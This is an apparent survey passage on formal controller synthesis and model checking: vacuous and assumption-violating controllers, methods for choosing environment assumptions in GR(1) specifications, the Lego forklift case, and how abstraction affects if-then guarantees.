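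Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues use an example with two processes, each with one output, to distinguish assume-guarantee synthesis from rational synthesis. The first process must turn its output on infinitely often, but never twice in a row. The second must repeat the first one's output one step later. A second process that simply copies the first one's output with this delay works with every correct version of the first, so it solves the assume-guarantee problem. If the second output must also never be off for two steps in a row, copying still works when the first process turns its output on every second step. But the first process would also be correct if it turned its output on only every third step, and then the second could not meet its requirements. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore has no solution, while rational synthesis accepts the alternating pair. That pair fails if another team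 later replaces the first process with a slower one that is still correct, so Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues find rational synthesis somewhat unsatisfactory for engineers who build a system in separate parts.

At the most demanding level of cooperative synthesis, the agent enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees, whatever the environment does. If no agent can do this, the method looks for one that needs some help from the environment. Non-conflictingness corresponds to one of these weaker levels. For full LTL, one procedure handles all the levels, but it takes doubly exponential time, which Ehlers and colleagues judge unsuitable for robots. Their own method for GR(1) fixes one level and takes singly exponential time. It requires that at every point some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees.

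For an agent that satisfies its specification, this requirement is equivalent to non-conflictingness as far as liveness is concerned, even though non-conflictingness refers only to the assumptions. This is because any continuation that satisfies the assumptions also satisfies the guarantees. Two groups, one working in robotics and the other in supervisory control theory, thus arrived at almost the same requirement, and both kept the complexity of GR(1).

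*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) addresses specifications that let a controller prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions. A kind controller never prevents the environment from satisfying any of them. The paper also gives heuristics that detect non-well-separation faster, so that an engineer can first check whether a kind controller is needed. Like a non-conflicting agent, a kind controller still relies on the environment, and it has no obligation to do its job if the environment could meet the assumptions but does not.

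### Agents that avoid the trigger

All these remedies protect the assumptions on the left of the main implication. A synthesized agent can be just as useless when every assumption holds, if it never triggers its guarantees. Suppose the courier robot's only guarantee is G(pickup → F delivery), which requires it to eventually deliver whatever it picks up. A robot that never picks anything up satisfies this guarantee whether or not the assumptions hold.

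Agents can also make a trigger irrelevant by responding all the time. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, use an arbiter with two clients, which must eventually answer each client's requests and never give both grants at once:

G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2) ∧ G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)

The smallest agent the tool finds has two states and alternates between the grants regardless of the requests. It passes vacuously by the replacement test, because replacing r1 with true strengthens the first requirement to GF g1, which the agent also satisfies.

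Bloem, Chockler and colleagues therefore add the test to the specification. For every variable in the formula, the agent must have at least one trace, called an interesting witness, on which the strengthened formula fails. For the courier robot, replacing delivery by false gives G ¬pickup, so some trace must contain a pickup. An LTL formula applies to all traces, so it can't express the requirement that such a trace exists. They extend bounded synthesis, in which a solver searches for an agent with a fixed number of states, to handle this requirement too. For the arbiter, the extended method returns another two-state agent, which can keep granting either client forever if the other makes no requests.

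Some witnesses exist regardless of what the agent does. Replacing g1 by false turns the first requirement into G ¬r1, which fails on some trace of every agent because the environment sets r1. Definitions of vacuity for model checking did not distinguish variables the agent controls from those the environment controls, but this distinction matters for synthesis.

Non-vacuity is a weak condition because it requires only one good trace from the start, called a witness. A robot that picks up a parcel only if the door opens and closes exactly 17 times in the first hour meets it, yet will almost never pick one up. Non-conflictingness is stronger, since it requires that every finite beginning can be extended to a good trace. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues recognize that a non-vacuous agent can still be uninteresting, so they let the tool continue. Each new agent must have all the interesting witnesses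 of the last and at least one more, until the user is satisfied. For some specifications this ends in a single best agent, and for others it ends in several that can't be ranked against each other. For some it never ends, because for every agent there is a less vacuous one.

The researchers conjecture that less vacuous agents are closer to what the designer wanted. They could not test this with industrial users, since none write specifications of real systems for synthesis. Instead, they deleted parts of complete published specifications and ran their tool on what was left. The resulting agents satisfied the original specifications, including the deleted parts. This is encouraging for forgotten requirements that happen to agree with the demand for varied behaviour. But a search for more varied behaviour could as easily produce an agent that breaks a safety rule, such as the forklift's rule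 never to lift while loaded.

### If the environment is hostile

Not everyone would call these agents defective. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, and it seems fair to win a contest by making the opponent break the rules. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues concede that the agent that never grants may be what the designer intends if the environment is purely adversarial, but not if the environment is the rest of the designer's own system.

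That concession is too broad. Suppose the other robot in the maze is an intruder and the designer would be glad to see it trapped. The agent from slugs does trap it, but it also stops visiting the goals the designer asked it to visit. If she would accept a trapped intruder in place of the visits, she can write "visit the goals infinitely often, or trap the intruder for good" as the guarantee. Everyone who reads the specification can then see the trade and disagree with it. If she instead relies on a false assumption to excuse the missed visits, the specification excuses them whenever any assumption fails, including assumptions about friendly parties.

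An intruder has no reason to keep visiting two cells for the agent's convenience, so assuming that it will is a mistake. A designer can reasonably assume only that an enemy is unable to do certain things. But if the agent drives the enemy into a position where the model leaves it no legal move, the real enemy will still do something. The agent has then won by reaching a state that the designer believed impossible, and the formula no longer constrains what happens next.

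*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a better case for tolerance. The assumptions may allow an input that cannot occur where the designer means to use the agent, and forcing a violation after such an input does no harm. The paper also has an example with two robots, in which the agent can trap the other robot by moving to a particular cell. A designer would want to know about that. The algorithm does not distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the strategy that forces the violation and decide whether it is harmless.

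In some games the agent can keep its guarantees only by blocking the environment, so no non-conflicting agent exists. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for an agent that does the least damage, but leave this to future work. D'Ippolito and his co-authors had already proposed a rule, best effort, that fits such cases. Under this rule, the agent may make the assumptions fail after some finite trace only if every other agent that achieves the guarantees would also have made them fail there. A robot that has to hold a fire door shut may pass this test, but the server that never grants fails it, because a server that grants at once achieves the guarantee and leaves its clients free to ask again.

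## Choosing environment assumptions

An environment assumption must be strong enough that some agent can satisfy the guarantees whenever it holds, but weak enough to be true where the agent will run. For the mine pump, either G ¬methane or G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) makes the two requirements realizable. In a mine with occasional gas leaks, G ¬methane fails at the first leak, while the weaker assumption holds until a leak and high water coincide.

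A synthesis tool can check whether an assumption is strong enough, because that depends only on the formula, but it has no information about the mine with which to check whether the assumption is true. Researchers therefore tend to look for weak assumptions as a substitute for true ones. If one assumption implies another, the weaker one holds wherever the stronger one does, and possibly elsewhere.

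### Assumptions that the agent does not need

The easiest way to weaken a specification's assumptions is to delete the ones it doesn't need. For example, the mine pump specification assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping end high water. It is realizable without this assumption, because the strategy of pumping only at the step after high water doesn't rely on it.

Keeping the assumption does harm. Suppose heavy rain keeps the water high from step 1 to step 20. The pump runs at steps 2 and 3, but the water is still high at step 4, which violates the assumption. Even under strict implication, the agent is then allowed to switch the pump off from step 4 on, although nothing prevents it from pumping.

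An engineer can find unnecessary assumptions by deleting them one at a time and checking whether the specification is still realizable. Sometimes either of two assumptions is enough without the other, as with G ¬methane and G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). She should then delete the stronger one, G ¬methane. She may need to restore a deleted assumption if she later adds a guarantee.

### The weakest assumption may be useless

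The weakest assumption that works may be a poor choice, because an assumption can work trivially. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann call an assumption ψ sufficient for a guarantee φ if ψ → φ is realizable. By this definition every guarantee is sufficient for itself, since every agent satisfies φ → φ.

Some sufficient assumptions are even weaker than the guarantee. Let φ stand for the pump's two requirements and take the assumption

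φ ∨ F pump

A pump that never runs satisfies the specification, because F pump is false on its traces and the assumption therefore holds only if φ does. Once the pump has run, the assumption is true whatever happens next, and the environment can force a violation by sending high water and methane together. This very weak assumption therefore allows only the idle pump. Chatterjee and colleagues observe more generally that ranking assumptions by implication leads to weakest assumptions that allow only a single agent.

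To exclude the worst cases, they also require that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the agent does. Their example is the guarantee out U in, where the agent sets out and the environment sets in. The assumption F in is sufficient and meets this requirement, because the environment can set in to true at any time. The assumption F out is also sufficient, but only because the agent can violate it by keeping out false forever, which the environment cannot prevent. The requirement therefore rules out F out, as well as the assumption "false". This is the strict guideline that Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues found rather strong.

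But the condition doesn't rule out φ ∨ F pump. An environment that never sends high water or methane satisfies φ, and therefore the assumption, whatever the pump does. Chatterjee and colleagues also want an assumption to leave the agent unrestricted and the environment as free as possible, but these aims are harder to define.

Even among acceptable assumptions there may be no weakest one. Take the guarantee

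(out U in1) ∨ (¬out U in2)

The agent can win by keeping `out` true if it may assume `F in1`, or by keeping `out` false if it may assume `F in2`. The disjunction `F in1 ∨ F in2` is not sufficient, because the agent has to choose a value for `out` before it knows which input will come. A single weakest assumption would have to cover both cases, so none exists.

### A request that the environment can cancel

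Chatterjee and colleagues met these difficulties while specifying hardware. A simplified version of one of their specifications has two guarantees:

G(req → X F grant)

G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)

Suppose a specification requires a grant at some step after every request, and forbids a grant at the step right after a cancellation or another grant. The environment sets req and cancel, and the agent chooses grant at each step before seeing them. If the environment makes a request at the first step and cancels at every step, the agent cannot grant after the first step. The request never gets its grant, so the specification is unrealizable.

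| Assumption | Sufficient? | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | yes | Forbids every cancellation, so the agent can ignore the signal |
| GF ¬cancel | yes | Restricts cancellations even when nobody sends a request |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | no | Counts a low cancel signal at the moment of the request, when it may be too early to help |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | yes | Restricts the environment only after a request |
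| G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | yes | Also lets the environment cancel for ever once the agent has granted |

The third row fails because the environment can leave a request unanswered without violating the assumption. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 while cancel is low. If the agent grants at step 1, the environment sends another request at step 1, again with cancel low, and cancels at every step from step 2 on. The agent can't grant at step 2, because it has just granted, and it can't grant later, because of the cancellations. If the agent doesn't grant at step 1, the environment starts cancelling at once and the request from step 0 stays unanswered. In both cases cancel is low at every step with a request, so the assumption holds.

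Infinitely many other sufficient assumptions lie between the third, which is insufficient, and the fourth, which is sufficient. The weakest that Chatterjee and colleagues write out is even longer and lifts every restriction as soon as the agent breaks its own second guarantee. It is good in principle, but few engineers would think of it, and dropping the X before the F makes it insufficient.

### Computing an assumption from the game

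Their algorithm avoids the idle pump problem by restricting only the environment's moves in the synthesis game. It works in two stages, one for safety and one for liveness.

For safety, the algorithm finds all states from which the agent and the environment could still satisfy the guarantees if they cooperated. It then forbids exactly those environment moves that lead out of this set. Forbidding them does not rule out any way of satisfying the guarantees, since none remains after such a move. The set of forbidden moves is the unique smallest one that suffices for the safety part without restricting the agent, and the algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the size of the game.

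In the mine, the only environment move with this effect is high water and methane at the same step, because no pump setting then satisfies both requirements. The computed assumption is that high water and methane never coincide as long as the agent has made no mistake, which is nearly the assumption that Georgescu and colleagues chose by hand. The computation does not produce the assumption about two steps of pumping.

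In the request example, the first stage forbids nothing, because the environment can always stop cancelling later. The whole assumption therefore comes from the second stage, which marks some of the environment's moves as fair. If the play passes through a state infinitely often, the environment must take each marked move from that state infinitely often. The algorithm starts with every environment move marked and removes marks one at a time, as long as the agent can still win. Every remaining mark is needed given the others, but removing marks in a different order might have left fewer. Finding the smallest possible set is NP-hard.

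To test whether the agent wins with a given set of marks, the algorithm replaces the environment's choice at each marked state with a random draw. If a play visits a marked state infinitely often, then with probability one it takes each move that has a positive chance at every visit infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent wins against every fair environment exactly when it wins the random game with probability one.

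The environment can always meet the final assumption on its own. In the request example, this assumption is weaker than GF ¬cancel. However, a person has to judge whether the assumption is true, and the algorithm returns it as an unreadable automaton that the algorithm's inventors could not write as an LTL formula. Alur and colleagues raise this objection and add that the repaired specification may not match what the designer intended.

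### Candidates from counterstrategies

Alur and colleagues look for short formulas that can serve as environment assumptions. When a specification is unrealizable, a tool can compute a counterstrategy, a strategy for the environment that makes every agent fail. Their algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph and searches for properties that hold on every run through it. Negating such a property gives a candidate assumption, because an environment that satisfies the assumption cannot follow the counterstrategy.

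| True of every run of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption |
|---|---|
| F p: p occurs at some point | G ¬p |
| FG p: p holds for ever from some step on | GF ¬p |
| F(p ∧ X q): q follows p at some point | G(p → X ¬q) |

The user picks the variables that may appear in candidate assumptions. The algorithm discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, since these would make the specification vacuously realizable. If no remaining candidate is enough to make the specification realizable, the algorithm adds each in turn, computes a new counterstrategy and continues, up to a depth the user sets.

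They tried the algorithm on a variant of the request example, with a signal *clear* in place of *cancel* and an added guarantee that valid grants occur infinitely often. The algorithm found several sufficient combinations. One was G(¬req ∨ ¬clear) ∧ G(req ∨ ¬clear), which looks harmless but is equivalent to G ¬clear. The candidates are the weakest of their form for the chosen variables, so the choice of variables matters. For a counterstrategy in which *clear* is always high and *req* is sometimes low, the algorithm proposes G(¬clear ∨ req) if the user allows both variables, and G ¬clear if the user allows only *clear*.

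A second test concerned a lift that may go up only when somebody has pressed a button. The designer adds the guarantee that the lift visits each of its three floors infinitely often, which fails if nobody ever presses a button. The algorithm proposed two alternative assumptions, that somebody presses a button infinitely often or that a press follows every step without one. Alur and colleagues reasonably prefer the first. Neither assumption holds in an empty building, and the designer might do better to drop the new guarantee than to assume that people will keep pressing buttons.

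Their third test was ARM's bus arbiter. They deleted the assumption that the device using the bus is ready infinitely often, GF ready, and the algorithm recovered it from one counterstrategy with five states. This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had allowed only the variable ready in assumptions of the GF form. Another assumption the algorithm proposed implied that one master never requests the bus after the first step.

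### Candidates from interpolants

Cavezza and Alrajeh's *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* uses Craig interpolants to select the variables, instead of leaving the choice to the user. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant explains the contradiction using only variables they share. It is a formula over those variables that follows from A and contradicts B.

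In the mine, the environment wins by raising both signals at step 0. A describes this run, highwater₀ ∧ methane₀. B contains the guarantees for the next step, highwater₀ → pump₁ and methane₀ → ¬pump₁. The interpolant is highwater₀ ∧ methane₀, which does not involve the pump. Its negation is a candidate assumption that rules out this run by requiring that the two signals not both be raised at step 0. The environment can still raise both later, so the search continues with a new counterstrategy.

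Cavezza and Alrajeh found that this method can also produce vacuous repairs. For the lift, the only candidate at first was the assumption that somebody has pressed a button at the start. The specification already assumed that nobody has, so any controller satisfies the combination. They had to write out one round of the counterstrategy's loop before the method gave the two useful candidates that Alur and colleagues had found. Their proof that the search always ends with a realizable specification also allows it to end with the assumption "false".

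They compared the method with Alur and colleagues' method on six specifications, for up to 24 hours each, and measured how often a candidate resolved the conflict among the guarantees that the counterstrategy exploited.

| Specification | Interpolants | Random choice of variables |
|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter, 2 masters | 88.17% | 5.48% |
| Bus arbiter, 4 masters | 100% | 1.03% |
| Bus arbiter, 8 masters | 100% | 0.39% |
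| Lego colour sorter | 45.09% | 1.6% |
| Self-balancing robot | 100% | 80.5% |
| Humanoid robot | 100% | 100% |

The older, competing method found no assumption that made the specification realizable for the eight-master arbiter or the colour sorter. For the two small robots, it found far more such assumptions than interpolation did (873 against 2 and 43 against 3), but it ran all day, while the interpolation search finished within ten seconds. A user is supposed to choose the variables for the older method, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage by using random subsets instead. The results do show how much that method depends on a user who already suspects where the problem is. The counts measure only realizability, and nobody checked how many of the 873 assumptions about the self-balancing robot are true.

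### Measuring weakness

With that many candidates, a designer needs a way to rank them. Implication ranks only some pairs. For example, GF b1, "somebody presses button 1 infinitely often", and GF(b2 ∨ b3) don't imply each other, although the second seems to require less of the environment.

Cavezza, Alrajeh and György's *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* instead measures how many different traces an assumption allows. Three true-or-false variables have 8 combinations, so without assumptions there are 8ⁿ possibilities for a trace's first *n* steps. The assumption G ¬methane leaves 4 combinations at each step, so there are 4ⁿ possibilities, or 8 to the power of 2*n*/3. The measure, a version of the Hausdorff dimension, is the factor 2/3. G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) leaves 6 combinations and has a measure of about 0.86, so it is a weaker assumption.

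An assumption such as GF ¬methane rules out no finite prefix of a trace, so its measure is 1, the same as for no assumption. Cavezza and colleagues therefore add a second number, which measures the traces that the liveness assumptions exclude. The weaker of two assumptions is the one with the larger first number or, if the first numbers are equal, the one with the smaller second number.

| Assumption added to the lift's specification | First number | Second number |
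|---|---|---|
| GF(b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3) | 0.7925 | 0.5 |
| GF(b2 ∨ b3) | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| GF b1 | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| After every step without a press, somebody presses a button | 0.7746 | 0 |

The measure orders assumptions from weakest to strongest, consistent with implication wherever implication applies. Among 36 pairs of candidate assumptions for the two-master arbiter, the measure distinguished 88.9% and implication 63.9%. Among 136 pairs for four masters, the shares were 79.4% and 69.1%. However, the measure misses some differences that implication detects. For example, it gives G stop and G(stop → X stop) the same value, although G stop is strictly stronger. For eight masters, measuring 158 candidates took 15 hours, nearly all spent building automata.

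The measure has a more basic limit as a guide to whether an assumption is true, because it counts all traces equally. It gives both G ¬methane and G ¬highwater a value of 2/3, but in a well-ventilated mine below the water table, G ¬methane may hold for decades while G ¬highwater is violated every week.

### Assumptions that another component must keep

Engineers can prove an assumption true if they also build the environment. *Decomposing formal specifications into assume-guarantee contracts for hierarchical system design* (Filippidis, 2019) describes a planetary rover whose arm can safely move faster when its camera delivers images faster. The camera's specification has to guarantee what the arm's specification assumes about images. Filippidis's algorithm starts from a specification of the whole system and constructs a realizable specification for each component. The component specifications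 together imply the original.

Components that make assumptions about each other can also satisfy their specifications vacuously. Suppose the arm guarantees GF move, assuming GF image, and the camera guarantees GF image, assuming GF move. If both do nothing forever, both assumptions fail and both components satisfy their specifications. To exclude this, Filippidis divides the liveness requirements between the components so that the dependencies among them contain no cycle. Such a division does not always exist in GR(1) form, even if every component can observe everything, but it does exist if the specifications may use extra variables that record what has happened so far.

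### Assumptions about a physical robot

A floor with boxes on it has no specification, so for *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert wrote all their assumptions by hand and tested the synthesized controllers on the real robot. Several assumptions about the forklift's surroundings are plausible, but each can fail.

| Assumption | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Backing up or turning eventually clears both distance sensors, unless the forklift drives forward or stops | obstacles box the forklift in |
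| Driving forward with cargo eventually leads to a station with room for it, unless the forklift backs up or stops | every station is full |
| The forklift meets at most two low obstacles between stations | somebody leaves a third box on the floor |
| After a command to lift or drop, the lifting motor eventually reports that it has finished | the motor jams |

The "unless" clauses are there because the forklift's own decisions affect whether it reaches a station. Without them, the assumption that it always finds a station would be false whenever it chose to stand still.

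Maoz and Ringert handled one hazard by changing the guarantee instead of the assumptions. The forklift's main goal is that, infinitely often, it drops cargo, somebody presses the emergency button, or it meets a low obstacle. If somebody keeps pressing the button, the forklift is excused only from delivering, whereas a broken liveness assumption would release it from all its liveness goals. The exception for obstacles is riskier, because the forklift could meet this goal without delivering anything by driving up to the same obstacle again and again.

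The most instructive failure came from an assumption missing from the formula, that every action would be complete by the next step. In the first version of the software, the controller waited two seconds after each step, long enough for the forklift to finish lifting or turning. When the same controller ran without the delay, the forklift drove over cargo that it should already have lifted. It also left a station while still lowering cargo, detected the falling cargo as an obstacle and tried to drive clear of it.

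The second version has no delay. Maoz and Ringert added a signal from the lifting motor and two assumptions about it: the motor eventually reports completion, and it reports only when the controller is waiting. They also added two guarantees, that the forklift stands still and sends no new lifting command while it waits. The specification grew from 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees to 9 and 14. Synthesis took about two seconds for either version, so they could quickly try a changed assumption on the computer. But the specification was realizable with and without the delay, so they could discover only by running the robot that one step of the model no longer matched one action of the machine.

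## What abstraction does to an if-then guarantee

The Lego forklift drove over its cargo because its model left out the time a lift takes. Engineers also leave out details on purpose, because the full system often has too many states for a model checker, and they call the simplified model an abstraction. If they build it correctly, anything they prove about all its traces also holds for the original system. For an if-then specification, they have to translate the "if" part and the "then" part by opposite rules, and even a correct proof on the abstraction doesn't show that the "if" part can come true in the original.

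### Why a proof carries over

The standard construction comes from *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994), which groups the states of the real system into cells. The abstract system has one state for each cell. It can start in a cell if the cell contains a real initial state, and it can step from cell S to cell T if a real step leads from a state in S to a state in T. A model that includes at least these starting points and steps is an over-approximation, meaning it has every behaviour of the original and perhaps more.

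Allowing the additional steps saves computing time. Finding the smallest possible set of steps can require a representation of the full system, which the engineers wanted to avoid. Clarke and colleagues instead abstract each basic operation in the program text separately, which is much easier but may allow steps that the smallest abstraction would not.

Proofs carry over from the abstraction to the real system because replacing each state in a real trace with its cell gives a trace that the abstract system can follow. If a model checker has shown that all abstract traces satisfy a formula, then all real traces satisfy it too, provided that the cells have the right labels. This holds for any formula about all traces, including every LTL formula. Failures do not always carry over, because a counterexample found on the abstraction may be spurious, meaning that it corresponds to no real trace.

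One example in the paper is a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. After each request, it must deliver either the correct product or an overflow signal. Clarke and colleagues replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by *m*, and checked that the result had the right remainder for *m* = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values that a 16-bit result can take, so the five remainders together determine the result. The checks took slightly less than 30 minutes and were impractical without the abstraction.

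### Which cells to label

A specification refers to real quantities, but an abstract trace consists of cells, so somebody has to decide in which cells a statement such as "the air is clear" counts as true. Suppose the mine's gas level ranges from 0 to 100, and "clear" means a level below 10. An engineer divides the range into three cells: [0, 5), [5, 15) and [15, 100]. The requirement is the one that keeps the pump from seizing up:

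GF clear → GF pump

Suppose also that the controller runs the pump exactly when the level is in the lowest cell. The engineer labels only that cell clear, since it is the only one in which every level is below 10. The check therefore passes.

If the real gas level stays at 8 forever, the air is clear at every step, so the assumption holds, but the pump never runs. The real system violates the requirement even though the check passed. The model checker correctly proved that the pump runs infinitely often if the level is below 5 infinitely often, but a trace that stays at 8 does not meet that condition.

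The correct rule follows from what has to be proved. Let φ be the assumption, ψ the guarantee, and φ′ and ψ′ their abstract versions.

1. The real trace satisfies φ.
2. Therefore its abstract trace satisfies φ′.
3. Therefore the abstract trace satisfies ψ′.
4. Therefore the real trace satisfies ψ.

The model checker proves only the step from line 2 to line 3. The step from line 1 to line 2 requires φ′ to hold wherever φ may hold, so in the assumption a cell counts as clear if at least one level in it is clear. The step from line 3 to line 4 requires ψ′ to hold only where ψ is certain to hold, so in the guarantee a cell counts as clear only if every level in it is clear.

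Pnueli (2008), in *Using Abstraction to Verify Arbitrary Temporal Properties*, states a rule that covers any LTL formula. The engineer first moves all negations inwards until they apply only to statements about single states. She then counts each such statement as true only in cells where every real state satisfies it. The pump's requirement becomes

FG ¬clear ∨ GF pump

and ¬clear is true in a cell only if no level in it is clear. That leaves only [15, 100], so the other two cells count as clear in the assumption, as before.

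A specification may therefore need two labels for the same word. Suppose the designer adds the guarantee G(pump → clear), so that the pump never runs in gassy air.

| Cell | "Clear" in the assumption | "Clear" in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 5) | yes | yes |
| [5, 15) | yes | no |
| [15, 100] | no | no |

With these labels the model checker finds the error and returns a trace that stays in [5, 15) with the pump off. The engineer can't repair the controller by running the pump in that cell too, because the level might be 12 and the new guarantee would fail. No controller that sees only the cells can pass, although one that pumps whenever the level is below 10 meets both real requirements. So a check with correct labels rejects every bad design but can also reject a good one.

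Dividing the middle cell at 10 fixes the problem here. Predicate abstraction makes such divisions systematically by using one true-or-false variable for each chosen statement about the data. Pnueli recommends starting with all the basic statements in the program's conditions and in the property. "Clear" is then a variable of the abstraction, so no cell contains both clear and unclear levels.

Such exact cells aren't always practical. Clarke and colleagues point out that a program that always signals an overflow would satisfy the multiplier's requirement. They added requirements about when an overflow may occur, and checked them on an abstraction that records only how many bits each number has. If the lengths of the two factors add up to 16 or less, the product fits in 16 bits and the program must not signal an overflow. If they add up to 18 or more, the product doesn't fit and the program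 must signal one. If they add up to 17, the product may or may not fit. For example, 255 × 256 fits and 255 × 511 does not, though both pairs have lengths 8 and 9.

By the labelling rule, the trigger "the product fits" should include operand lengths that add up to 17, because a product of such operands may fit. But then the check would fail on a correct multiplier, which has to signal an overflow for 255 × 511. Clarke and colleagues left those lengths out. Their proof is sound for the formulas they wrote, but a multiplier that wrongly signals an overflow for 255 × 256 would satisfy all those formulas.

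### Witnesses do not carry over

A correctly labelled abstraction can still hide a vacuous pass. Consider a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 4. The requirement is that a count of 3 is always followed by a count of at least 4:

G(count = 3 → X count ≥ 4)

The engineer uses the cells {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. In {2, 3} the count may be 3, so by the rule the trigger is true there. The consequent is true only in {4, 5}.

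| | Real counter | Abstract counter |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0, 2, 4, 0, … | {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {0, 1}, … |
| G(count = 3 → X count ≥ 4) | passes | passes |
| The same with the consequent replaced by false | passes | fails |
| The same with the trigger replaced by true | fails | fails |

Both strengthened formulas fail on the abstraction, so the pass there is non-vacuous and the model checker can produce a witness. The real counter passes only because it never reaches 3.

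The abstract counter in this example has no additional steps, so the false witness comes entirely from the label on {2, 3}. Exact labels would not prevent the problem, because additional steps can also produce a false witness. Suppose the engineer uses the cells {0, 1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}, which give exact labels for both statements in the requirement. The counter's rule also applies to odd numbers, so it leads from 1 to 3. The real counter never reaches 1, but the abstract one groups 1 with 0, so it can step from {0, 1, 2} to {3}. The trigger then occurs in the abstract counter, and the pass again looks non-vacuous.

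Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that if a formula about all traces passes vacuously on an over-approximation, it also passes vacuously on the real system, because the strengthened formula is itself about all traces and so its proof carries over. The converse fails, and they give a small counterexample with the formula AG(p → AX q). A vacuity alarm on an abstraction is therefore always genuine, but the real system may still satisfy the formula vacuously when the abstraction raises no alarm. In ordinary checks on an abstraction, by contrast, passes are reliable and alarms may be false.

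The guarantee about alarms depends on the definition of vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove it for bisimulation vacuity, and therefore for trace vacuity on LTL formulas. It fails for formula vacuity and structure vacuity when a variable occurs with both polarities.

A witness found in the abstraction doesn't carry over to the real system, because the real system may lack that trace. Clarke and colleagues point out that the same applies to the absence of deadlock. To prove on an abstraction that the real system never gets stuck, engineers have to prove the stronger property that it always makes progress. One of the three adds in a footnote that engineers should want this anyway, since he prefers "systems that will do something useful to those that might". His advice doesn't help with triggers that the environment controls, because the stronger property would be that every trace contains a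 request, which no server can ensure.

An engineer can look for a real witness by replaying the abstract one on the real system. The real counter starts at 0 and is at 2 after one step, but the witness needs a 3 in that position, so the replay fails and the witness is spurious. A failed replay rules out only one witness, so the engineer has to try others or use finer cells. She can also build the opposite kind of abstraction, which has a step from S to T only if every real state in S has a step into T. If each cell's labels also hold for every state in it, every abstract witness corresponds to a real one, but the abstraction may have no witness even when the real system does. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) describes the abstraction methods of the time as inherently incomplete for properties about the existence of traces, and proposes abstract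 states that a tool can break down into more precise ones when it needs to.

Assumptions have the same problem. If an engineer assumes GF(count = 3), the abstract counter satisfies the assumption because it passes through {2, 3} in every round, so a check that the assumptions are consistent with the model would pass. But the real counter never satisfies the assumption, so it satisfies any requirement that has this assumption on the left of the implication.

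The mine example can have the same defect. Suppose that gas seeps from the rock and keeps the real level at 12 or above. In the abstraction, the level can return again and again to [5, 15), where the air may be clear, so GF clear looks achievable. In reality the level never falls below 10, so the air is never clear, and a controller that never runs the pump satisfies the requirement. Non-conflicting agents don't solve this, because the path to clear air that they leave open may exist only in the abstraction.

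### Too many behaviours or too few

An environment model can be wrong by allowing too much or too little, and the consequences differ. If a model of the mine lets the gas level jump from 0 to 100 in one step, although real gas takes minutes to build up, the controller has to handle jumps that never happen. This may make the check fail or the specification unrealizable, but any proof covers every real trace.

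Now suppose the engineer assumes that no leak lasts longer than ten minutes. The proof then covers only traces without longer leaks, so it gives no assurance once a real leak exceeds that limit. This is true whether the engineer writes the assumption into the formula or builds it into the model as a constraint on its steps.

An engineer can safely remove behaviours from an over-approximation if she proves that the real system doesn't have them. Synthesis from specifications about numbers relies on this. Maderbacher and Bloem survey methods that turn such a specification into an LTL formula over true-or-false variables and pass it to an existing synthesis tool. If two of these variables stand for v < 5 and v < 10 and can vary independently, the first can be true while the second is false, which is impossible for any number. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*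 (2025) builds on a method that adds a formula to rule this out. The formula follows from the arithmetic, so it excludes no real behaviour, and the new specification is realizable exactly when the original is.

### Spurious loops and added fairness

Liveness requirements often fail on an abstraction because of a loop that the real system doesn't have. Suppose that a fan lowers the gas level by one unit at each step while it runs. Starting from 100, the level drops below 15 after 86 steps. Let *high* mean that the level is in the cell [15, 100]. The step from 100 to 99 stays inside this cell, so the abstract system can remain there forever with the fan running. The requirement

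G fan → F ¬high

therefore fails, with that loop as the counterexample.

One response is to split the cell. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* automates this by using spurious counterexamples to decide where the abstraction needs more detail. In the mine, removing the loop would take more than 80 cells, since every cell wider than one unit contains a step that stays inside it. Splitting never succeeds for quantities without an upper limit. Pnueli's example is a program that starts with any natural number and counts down to 0. Every run ends, but there is no limit on how long a run can be. A finite-state program with arbitrarily long runs must repeat a state in some of them, so it can also run forever. No finite abstraction can therefore prove that the countdown ends.

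Pnueli's solution is to add a monitor, an extra component that records whether the number has just gone down, gone up or stayed the same. The monitor's fairness condition requires that if the number goes down infinitely often, it also goes up infinitely often. Every sequence of natural numbers satisfies this, because a number that kept falling and rose only finitely often would drop below 0. The condition therefore removes no real trace, but it does remove the abstract loop in which the number keeps falling and never rises. With the monitor added, the countdown program passes the check.

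Replaying a counterexample's abstract loop on the real program shows when a monitor is needed. If the replay returns to the same real state, the loop is real and the requirement is false. If it gets stuck, the cells are too coarse. If it returns to the same cell but in a different real state, such as 3 instead of 4, the program has not actually looped, and the tool looks for a quantity that decreases on each pass. *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction* proves that some monitor and some finite abstraction are enough to prove any temporal-logic property a system has, but the theorem gives no automatic way to find them.

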